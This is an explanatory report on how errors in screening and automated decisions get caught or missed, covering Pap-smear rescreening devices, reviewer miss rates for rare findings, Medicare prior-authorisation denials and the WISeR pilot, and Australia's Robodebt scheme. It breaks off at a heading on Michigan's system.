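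Reviewers miss some of the 25 errors in the sample. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a clinical trial that compared human and machine-assisted reading. People who reread slides in the routine way missed 73% of the abnormal ones, counting cells of uncertain significance as abnormal, which was more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. At that rate, the laboratory in the example would find about 7 of its 250 errors by rereading a tenth of its slides, and about 68 by rereading all of them.

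Renshaw and colleagues conclude that laboratories can't use routine rereading to calculate how often the first reader misses something. In the example, finding 7 errors in 5,000 slides would give an estimated error rate of 0.14%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

The sample is even weaker as a test of individual cytologists, although the regulation requires laboratories to compare each person's reviewed cases with the overall results. If a cytologist reads 5,000 slides as normal in a year and is wrong about 0.5% of them, the 500 slides that reviewers reread contain two or three errors, and the reviewers have about a 50% chance of finding none of them. If a colleague makes twice as many mistakes, the chance of finding none is still 26%.

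### AutoPap and PAPNET

By early 1998 the FDA had approved several computerised devices for rereading smears. NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC scanned the slides that people had read as normal and scored each for how likely it was to be abnormal. Cytologists then reread the slides with the highest scores, usually about the top tenth.

PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems, selected parts of each slide. *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996) describes its use by a Sydney laboratory, which sent its slides to Hong Kong. There an automated microscope scanned them and a neural network picked the 128 highest-ranking images from each. Cytologists in Sydney viewed those images on a monitor and went back to the microscope if anything looked suspicious. A person therefore saw a small part of every slide with PAPNET, whereas with AutoPap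 nobody rechecked the 90% of slides that scored low.

Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested whether the tenth of slides that AutoPap selected contained more of the missed abnormalities than a random tenth would. Six centres ran the machine on 14,914 cases that people had read as negative. Cytologists also reread every case to identify the false negatives. AutoPap's top tenth contained 35% of all the false negatives, and 52% of those that were low-grade lesions or worse. A random tenth would on average contain 10%.

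Patten worked for NeoPath. The trial also took its list of errors from human rereading, and routine rereading misses most errors. The machine's 35% share therefore counts only errors that people saw on a second look. Its share of the errors that people missed twice could be higher or lower.

In the trial that Renshaw and colleagues analysed, manual rereading found 11 abnormal slides and AutoPap-assisted rereading found 80. The miss rate was 34% with AutoPap and 73% without it. If those rates are the share of misread slides in each reread set that reviewers missed again, the manual set contained about 41 misread slides and the AutoPap set about 121. AutoPap would then have put more errors in front of the reviewers and made them more likely to recognise each one. The difference in the number of errors could partly reflect how many slides people reread with each method.

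The table applies these results to the laboratory with 250 errors. For the machine-ranked tenth, the lower figure assumes that reviewers miss 73% of the errors in the slides they recheck, and the higher figure assumes that they miss 34%. The hours do not include scanning.

| Slides reread | Number | Hours | Errors among them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 5,000 | 400 | 25 | 7 |
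| Machine-ranked tenth | 5,000 | 400 | 88 | 24 to 58 |
| All slides read as normal | 50,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 68 |

If the higher figure is right, rereading the tenth of slides that the machine selects finds nearly as many errors as rereading every slide, in a tenth of the time. It still leaves 162 errors among the slides that nobody rereads. A laboratory that stopped rereading a random sample would also lose its estimate of the overall error rate, though that estimate is already poor because reviewers miss 73% of errors.

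### Was PAPNET worth the money?

The Sydney laboratory put 54,658 normal smears through PAPNET in 1995 and reclassified 266 of them, or one in 205, as abnormal. Most were low-grade, and 17 were high-grade. Biopsy follow-up was still incomplete but had confirmed 22 high-grade lesions that manual screening had missed. The cytologists using PAPNET had noticed seven of these but graded them too low.

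The laboratory also mixed in 1,022 smears that it had previously read as abnormal, without telling the cytologists which they were. Using PAPNET, the cytologists called 112 of these smears normal, all of them low-grade or uncertain. They caught all 124 high-grade lesions and cancers, though by the rule of three this is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.4%. They read an average of 126 slides a day with PAPNET, compared with 42 with the microscope. Their trust in the images varied widely, and some went back to the microscope for 10% of cases while others did so for 90%.

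O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues' *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears* (1998) reported a much lower yield from 5,478 smears taken at US Air Force clinics. PAPNET sent 1,614 of them (29%) for another examination under the microscope. An expert panel eventually reclassified six, or one in 913 of all the smears, but only as having atypical cells of uncertain significance. One of those six patients turned out to have a low-grade lesion. Each additional abnormal finding cost between $5,825 and $33,781.

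Neuromedical Systems called the comparison unfair. Its vice president, Andrew Panagy, pointed out in Relias Media's *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says* that people had already screened the slides more than once, and said it was amazing that PAPNET had found anything. The earlier screening explains at least part of the low yield, but it also suggests that the machine adds less in a laboratory that already checks its work well. O'Leary acknowledged that his patients had good access to health care, and said he did not know whether that mattered.

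PAPNET also cost more than its alternatives. CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* gave a price of $30 to $40 a smear for PAPNET and $8 to $12 for AutoPap, which was cheaper partly because laboratories could run it themselves. A laboratory that handled 6,000 smears a year estimated that rechecking all its normal slides with PAPNET would cost $102,600 a year, while having a second cytologist reread them by hand would cost $11,977. Insurers mostly did not cover PAPNET, according to Relias Media's *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned*, so patients paid the extra themselves.

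At $30 to $40 a slide, the Sydney rereading would have cost $1.6 million to $2.2 million, or roughly $75,000 to $99,000 for each of the 22 confirmed high-grade lesions. Whether that is too much depends on how many of those lesions would have become cancer before the next smear detected them. Neither study measured this. O'Leary and colleagues said the cost should be weighed against the expected reduction in deaths.

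A later trial tested PAPNET as a replacement for the first reading. PAPNET detected four more true abnormalities than manual reading and produced two more false alarms, differences small enough to be due to chance. AAFP's *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears*, a summary for family doctors, concluded that laboratories should choose between the two on cost.

### Why people miss rare abnormalities

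Rereading may work so badly partly because abnormal slides are rare. Researchers showed photographs of cells to cytologists in Boston and South Wales. In one condition half the photographs contained abnormal cells, and in the other only 2% or 5% did. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormalities when they were common and 30% when they were rare. In South Wales the miss rate rose from 27% to 42%. The two groups saw different photographs, so their rates can't be compared with each other.

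A photograph in an experiment is much simpler than a patient's slide, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect in a working clinic, with breast X-rays, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they slipped 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 X-rays in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

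The frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings, since the radiologists also knew that the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have had the opposite effect, because people have more reason to be careful when they think the patients are real. They attribute the effect mainly to a shift in judgment. When a finding is rare, people stop searching sooner and become less willing to call a doubtful case positive.

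This makes checking every output of an accurate system less productive. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs and a reviewer catches 70% of them, or 140. The developer then improves the system until it makes only 20 errors. If the reviewer now catches only 50%, they correct 10 errors in the same number of hours, one-fourteenth as many as before. The public is better off, because 10 errors get through instead of 60, but that drop is due to the developer's improvements rather than the review.

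Machine selection should help by making errors more common among the slides a person reads, but AutoPap probably doesn't raise the error rate enough for this to explain its results. If 0.5% of normal readings are wrong and the tenth of slides the machine ranks highest contains 35% of the errors, the error rate in that tenth is 1.75%. This is still below the rate in the rare condition of the experiment with cytologists. The machine may also have picked slides on which the abnormality was easier to see, or reviewers may have looked harder because they knew the machine had flagged them.

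Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could routinely plant known cases as quality control. Because the organisation knows how many planted errors the reviewers should have found, it could measure how many they missed, which ordinary rereading cannot show. Planting enough of them might also keep reviewers alert, but it takes time. To raise the share of abnormal slides from 0.5% to 10%, a laboratory would have to add about 106 known abnormal slides to every 1,000.

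### When the machine looks first

Later devices guided the first reading. In Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, a computer picks 22 small areas of each slide for the cytologist to examine. BD's FocalPoint system picks 10. If those areas look normal, the cytologist can report the slide as normal without looking at the rest. In the trials that the FDA based its approval on, cytologists went on to read 22% of slides in full with ThinPrep and 31% with FocalPoint. No person read the other slides in full, except those in the 10% recheck.

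The trials had to show only that machine-assisted reading was as accurate as manual reading, because the expected benefit was speed. Faison estimated that examining the selected areas takes about 1.35 minutes, against 4.8 for a full slide. The FDA at first allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep, on the assumption that cytologists would read about 22% in full. In a laboratory with more abnormal slides, the same limit would have forced cytologists to rush. The agency therefore set a limit of 100 a day, counting a slide as half if only the selected areas are examined and as one and a half if it is then read in full. If 22% are read in full, as in the trial, a cytologist can examine about 139 slides a day.

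Hologic's newer Genius system, which the FDA cleared in 2024, replaces the microscope with a digital image of the slide. An AI algorithm selects objects of interest and displays them in a gallery, according to Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024). The cytologist can view the whole slide beside the gallery, but Hologic's *Genius Cervical AI* advertises that reviewers can interpret a case from the gallery alone.

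Laboratories have strong reasons to want this, including the staff shortages, growing numbers of tests and tight deadlines listed in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, published in July 2026. The time savings look large. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a review from the same month, describes a test on 890 smears in which reading took 37 to 77 seconds a slide, compared with three to five minutes with an earlier Hologic system. Reviewers detected 98.2% to 100% of the abnormal slides, including those with cells of uncertain significance. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears AI-Powered Digital Cytology Platform for Cervical Cancer* cites a reported 28% reduction in missed lesions that were high-grade or worse, compared with the microscope.

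*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, from September 2025, also cites earlier studies in which Genius was faster and found more high-grade disease than the ThinPrep Imaging System. These results are encouraging, but the 890 smears provide little evidence about how often the most serious disease is missed. If 1.5% of them were high-grade, as in the ThinPrep trial, there were only about 13. Finding all 13 would not rule out missing a fifth of such lesions in routine use.

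A second cytologist who looks at the same gallery may notice an abnormal cell that the first one misjudged, but finding a cell that the algorithm left out requires searching the whole slide. Searching a random tenth of slides in full would show how often the algorithm omits abnormal cells, provided the laboratory plants known cases to measure how many the readers miss. Searching the full slides of women who test positive for HPV would probably find more omissions per hour, because abnormal cells are more common on their slides.

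## Health insurance denials: patient appeals and compulsory clinician review

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan is much better placed to complain than a woman whose laboratory wrongly reads her smear as normal. The insurer should send the patient a letter about the refusal, and the doctor who ordered the scan can support an appeal. Yet people in private Medicare plans appeal only about one refusal in nine. A California law and a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026 both require a clinician to review refusals whether or not the patient objects.

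### How insurers decide, and how patients appeal

*Prior authorisation* is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor sends a request with medical records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary and whether its rules cover it. The insurer may approve only part of a request, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, comes in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each service, and doctors need prior authorisation for only a short list of services. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer receives a fixed sum for each member and can keep more of it by paying for less care. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorisation for some services, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

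Software can compare a request with the coverage criteria, approve simple requests, pass others to a person, or predict how long a patient will need care. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that Medicare Advantage plans already use AI in prior authorisation, and that patient advocates accuse some plans of letting it decide requests without a person. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, have filed patents on software that would write requests, decide them, appeal the refusals and review the appeals, though a patent doesn't show that a company uses the software.

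The national statistics on denials include decisions made with and without AI but do not distinguish between them, so they can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than people do.

A patient first appeals to the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, an independent contractor then reviews denials that the insurer upholds, and further appeals can go to an administrative law judge and eventually a federal court. Members of other plans may have a right to external review by an independent third party, depending on the type of claim.

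### How many denials people appeal

The health policy organisation KFF analyses figures that insurers report to the government. The table combines its two latest analyses, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The marketplace plans are those that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov, and their figures are for doctors and hospitals in the plan's network.

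| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 | Marketplace plans, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Before treatment | Before treatment | Bill after treatment |
| Decisions | 52.8 million | 261,000 | 451 million |
| Denied | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 72,000 (27.6%) | 85 million (19%) |
| Take-up of appeals | 11.5% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Reversal rate | 80.7% | 28.7% | 34–37% |
| AI involved? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

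The marketplace reversal rate is given as a range because KFF says insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its published counts work out to 63%.

In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers have reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year since then. Most people still don't appeal, and about 3.6 million denials went uncontested in 2024.

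The marketplace appeal rate of 0.3% probably understates how often people appeal when they have something to lose, because these patients have already had the treatment and many of the denials concern duplicate bills or missing information. Only 5% of insurers' stated reasons were about medical necessity. KFF also counts a bill as denied even if the doctor sent a new bill for the same treatment and the insurer paid it. But it also matters that many people don't know they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of marketplace members knew that they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, compared with 58% of people with Medicare.

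Selection made Texas districts' rescoring requests hard to interpret. It also affects insurance appeals, but it can't explain all the differences between insurers. If people appealed only their strongest cases, the insurer with the lowest appeal rate should have one of the highest reversal rates. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser has the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, but also the lowest reversal rate, at 51%, compared with 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle many disagreements before they become formal denials.

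Some members of Congress have proposed penalising insurers that lose too many appeals. An insurer could avoid that penalty by making better first decisions, but also by rejecting more appeals.

### The inspector general's random sample

To find out how many denials are wrong, someone has to examine those that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80% of members. The office, which audits the US health department, drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, stratified by the number each insurer had issued. Three were ineligible, which left 247.

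Specialists in coverage rules checked each file, and a doctor examined the cases that depended on medical necessity. If that doctor thought the treatment was necessary, or was unsure, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the office counted it as necessary. The review found that an estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met the coverage rules of traditional Medicare (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). The study did not separate decisions that involved AI.

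One common cause of these denials was that insurers applied their own clinical criteria. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. In other cases, the insurer asked for documents already in the file.

The office cautioned that some of the denials counted in the 13.3% may have been permissible, even though traditional Medicare would have paid, because Medicare's guidance at the time was too vague to settle whether insurers could add criteria like these. Since 2024, a rule has required insurers to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare, so the share may have fallen if insurers obey it.

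### A thousand denials

Patients or their doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials in the 2024 data, and insurers reversed 93 of those 115 at least in part.

In the inspector general's study, 133 of 1,000 denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed 28 of those 133 denials within three months, mostly after an appeal, and left the other 105 in place.

The 80.7% reversal rate does not apply to all 1,000 denials. If it did, 807 would have been wrong, six times the inspector general's estimate. The study found that 105 of the 133 wrong denials remained, not the 40 that would be left by subtracting all 93 reversals.

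The difference in years explains part of that gap. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials, so insurers would have reversed a little over 60 in 1,000. That is still more than twice the 28 in the study. Some reversals came later than three months, but many were probably of denials that the inspector general would not have counted as wrong. An insurer may be right to refuse a request that lacks a test result, and right to approve it once the doctor sends the result with the appeal. Insurers may also judge appeals by different rules from Medicare's. An insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI scan may uphold a refusal because there was no X-ray, although Medicare's rules don't require one.

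The study gives an estimate of the share of errors caught, which the appeal statistics can't provide. Insurers corrected 28 of 133 wrong denials, or 21%. In the request formula (awareness × filing × reversal when wrong), the last factor was 100% for prior authorisation in this sample, because insurers reversed every wrong denial that someone appealed. That was only about seven cases (2.8% of 247), and seven reversals out of seven are compatible with a true rate as low as 65%. Even so, wrong denials went uncorrected mainly because patients and doctors did not appeal them.

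The same study looked at refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received. Insurers reversed 35% of these wrong denials within three months. The unpaid party was usually a hospital or doctor with staff who regularly handle such disputes.

In one sampled case, an insurer's system had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and treated the therapist as outside its network. After the inspector general asked for the file, the insurer found that the same error might have affected 163 more payment requests.

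The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, already reviews a sample of denials when it audits an insurer. The inspector general noted that CMS doesn't use the sample to calculate how often insurers wrongly refuse requests.

### Review before the refusal

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires clinician review even if the patient never appeals. It bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The ban does not cover approvals.

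Medicare's pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), has a similar rule. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS says that only appropriately licensed clinicians can recommend against payment. The pilot covers traditional Medicare in six states and requires prior authorisation for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Doctors who don't ask in advance face a review before Medicare pays them. In each state, one technology company handles the requests and may use AI to compare them with Medicare's existing rules.

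Compulsory review would reach every wrong denial, but it takes far more reviewer time than appeals do. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials, the reviews would take about 683,000 hours a year, or the work of about 410 people. Appeals would require ten minutes each for only about 470,000 cases.

WISeR's main weakness is how CMS pays the companies. They receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts that share at up to 25% and reports that CMS's own actuary warned it gave the companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS disagrees and, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), holds that the companies' incentive is to decide correctly the first time, because CMS will monitor denials and can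 cut their pay or remove them.

A company also loses its payment for any denial overturned on appeal. Suppose it earns $250 for refusing a $1,000 procedure. If such refusals are wrong, people appeal 6.4% of them (the 2022 rate for traditional Medicare), and every appeal succeeds, the company still earns an average of $234 per refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records on the pilot, found that low scores for accuracy and timeliness reduce payments by only 5–10%. With the full 10% cut, the average is still about $210. The threat of removal may deter a company more, but only if CMS can identify wrong denials without relying on appeals.

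### WISeR's first ten months

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records EFF obtained. Virtix Health, which handles Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. In 2024, CMS refused 22.9% of prior authorisation requests in traditional Medicare, but those requests were for different services. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. All six companies work in a programme built around AI, but EFF says that little is known about their systems, and the totals don't show how many refusals AI had recommended.

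Delays are easier to establish. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets a 72-hour limit for decisions, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, and some of Virtix's were blank or incomplete. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

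Missing letters also disable appeals, since patients can hardly contest a refusal they have not heard about.

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes the best evidence so far on how the WISeR pilot affects care. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the first six months after it. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other WISeR services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped ordering the procedures, which would leave no refusal for a clinician to review or a patient to appeal.

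Prior authorisation burdens both doctors and patients. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to be approved, and hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork. The possible savings are large in absolute terms, since traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on these services in 2024. But 83% of that went on skin substitutes, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, a reprint of a KFF analysis, projects a modest effect in the first year. Rising prices drive much of the growth in that spending, and prior authorisation does not directly affect prices.

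Congress has come close to stopping the pilot. In May the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have first sent Congress the document that launched the pilot. In June a Republican-led House committee approved a ban on funding it, but in July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that currently funds the government, including WISeR, expires on 11 December 2026.

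### How closely do clinicians look?

Requiring a clinician to decide is useful only if the clinician might disagree with the machine. The best-known evidence that clinicians may simply approve its output concerns bills for treatment already given. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests that Cigna would not pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and does not deny anyone care, because the patients have already had the procedures.

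Those reviews took 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. At 1.2 seconds per denial, one doctor could sign all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in about ten months. Some reviews, such as checking for a duplicate bill, don't need ten minutes, but no doctor can consider a patient's history in a second.

The lawsuits over nH Predict are weaker evidence because they rest on allegations. The software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a 2023 suit, families of UnitedHealth members claimed that the company used these estimates to cut off care and overrode the patients' own doctors. They also claimed that the tool had a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of members appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage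 decisions. In February 2025 a judge let the breach of contract claims proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Clinicians can also take their time over a request and still refuse it wrongly. At the insurers in the inspector general's study, clinical staff had reviewed prior authorisation requests, yet 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. In one case a medical director refused an MRI scan to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment, which the insurer's criteria required but Medicare's did not. A second clinician who followed the same criteria would have refused the scan too.

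The published WISeR records show how long doctors waited for an answer, but not how long clinicians spent on each file. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expect clinicians with heavy workloads to defer to the AI. That is plausible, and CMS could test it by hiding the machine's recommendation from clinicians in a random sample of cases. If clinicians refuse requests much more often when they see a recommendation to refuse than when they judge similar cases without seeing it, they are deferring to the machine. CMS could also plant requests that clearly meet the rules, as Evans and colleagues suggested for X-rays, and count how many the clinicians refuse.

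States have begun to regulate how insurers review denials. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and forbids the director from relying solely on another source's recommendation. Courts and regulators face the same problem with automated dismissals, where the legal question is whether human involvement was meaningful.

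### Wrongful approvals

California's law and WISeR's clinician rule do not apply to approvals. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, there would be 487,000 wrongful approvals. Applying the inspector general's 13.3% rate to that year's denials would give about 545,000 wrongful denials. Patients and doctors have no reason to report a wrongful approval, even though an unnecessary operation can harm the patient as well as waste money.

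There is a good argument for checking only denials. A Medicare Advantage insurer loses money on every treatment it approves by mistake, and a WISeR company earns nothing from an approval, so both already have a reason to look for mistaken approvals. Neither gains financially from finding a wrongful denial, so compulsory review adds checks where payers are least likely to make them on their own.

But those interests don't always prevent wrongful approvals. About a month before WISeR began, the Ohio contractor Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. A clinician who reviews only refusals would have had nothing to review. The clinician rule also makes refusals more expensive to issue than approvals, which software can grant in seconds. An insurer might then approve cheap, doubtful requests to save a doctor's time.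 That may well be sensible for a $95 injection, but it would still increase wrongful approvals.

The inspector general sampled only denials. If the share of denials that were wrong was the same in 2024 as in 2019, insurers wrongly denied about 1% of all requests in 2024. Estimating the share they wrongly approved would require the same review of a random sample of approvals.

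## Automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan

In the 2010s, two governments let software issue demands for money without an official examining them first. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed welfare overpayments from several hundred thousand people. Michigan used MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed workers of fraud. Both systems applied fixed rules and did not learn from data, so few people would call them AI today. They are relevant because they made decisions in bulk, and each decision stood unless the person contested it. Officials later reviewed many of the uncontested decisions, and those reviews show how many errors had remained uncorrected.

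### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian welfare payments fall as a person's fortnightly earnings rise, and people with irregular work report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office holds the total that an employer reports for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt, which began with trials in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, compared the two figures. If they differed and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight, a method called income averaging.

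Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit, then has no work for the other 13 fortnights and receives a benefit. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. To keep the rule simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13, or A$2,600 in total, although she owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% penalty.

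Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount throughout the period the employer reports, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. In July 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of this before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the debts that staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure doesn't measure how large the differences were. Government lawyers also advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that how income was assessed would not change.

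### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department picked about 20,000 files a year that showed the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. Under Robodebt, people received an income figure and had to disprove it themselves. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

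The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how hard it was to reply to the letters. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off them to make people respond online. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business.

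In the 2015 trials, about 60% of people did not respond. The department wrote to the last address it had, or to an online account that a former recipient might no longer check. Other people logged on and confirmed the correct income total from their employer without being warned that the system would spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

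The request formula (awareness × filing × reversal when wrong) applies to errors that exist before the person has a chance to notice them. In Robodebt, missing the first letter helped cause the error. People who had moved house were therefore more likely to receive a false debt and less likely to contest it, and some first heard of it from a debt collector.

The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. The other 20% went to people who had managed to clear up the discrepancy, so any false debts were among the 80%. Critics called the 20% an error rate, which meant that they and the department were arguing over the wrong figure.

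In early 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the system could average someone's income. This did little to solve the problem, because the department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

### What happened when people won

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Its first tier heard these cases in private, usually without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second review, and the tribunal usually published those decisions. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the first tier questioned averaging as proof of a debt in 431 decisions and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114 others. Roughly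 four in five of these decisions therefore went against averaging.

The department did not take any of the 431 to the second tier. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaging was unlawful. Before ruling, he had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions did not address whether averaging was lawful. After the ruling, the department decided it had no grounds for a challenge, but it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against challenging another decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

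The department carried out the tribunal's orders in each case but went on averaging other people's incomes. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reported the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The department justified this on the ground that some tribunal members accepted averaging. In Massachusetts, by contrast, after one teacher reported a scoring fault, the state looked for the same fault elsewhere and about 1,400 essays received new scores.

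The government eventually refunded about 381,000 people, roughly 880 for every tribunal decision against averaging. This ratio understates how many people succeeded in contesting a debt, since others got theirs changed earlier by sending payslips. But even ten times as many tribunal wins would have corrected only about 1% of the debts if the department treated each win as a separate case. The inquiry called Robodebt a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

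Going to court was no more effective at first. In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The department recalculated it from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case. A successful challenge could therefore prevent a ruling that would have helped everyone else. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, applied in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government settled Amato's case, agreed to a court declaration to the same effect, and announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income.

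People other than recipients had raised concerns much earlier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told colleagues about hers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened his own investigation in 2017. Officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then sent it with a false account of how the scheme had changed. In his report, the Ombudsman did not question whether averaging was lawful, and ministers used the report to defend the scheme. Independent inspection failed because the Ombudsman relied on the department's account of its own conduct.

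In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to the 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. An earlier report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, some of whom had never repaid anything. The government settled a class action in November 2020 for A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion, but the inquiry put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million, not including the A$475 million agreed in 2025.

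### Michigan's fraud findings

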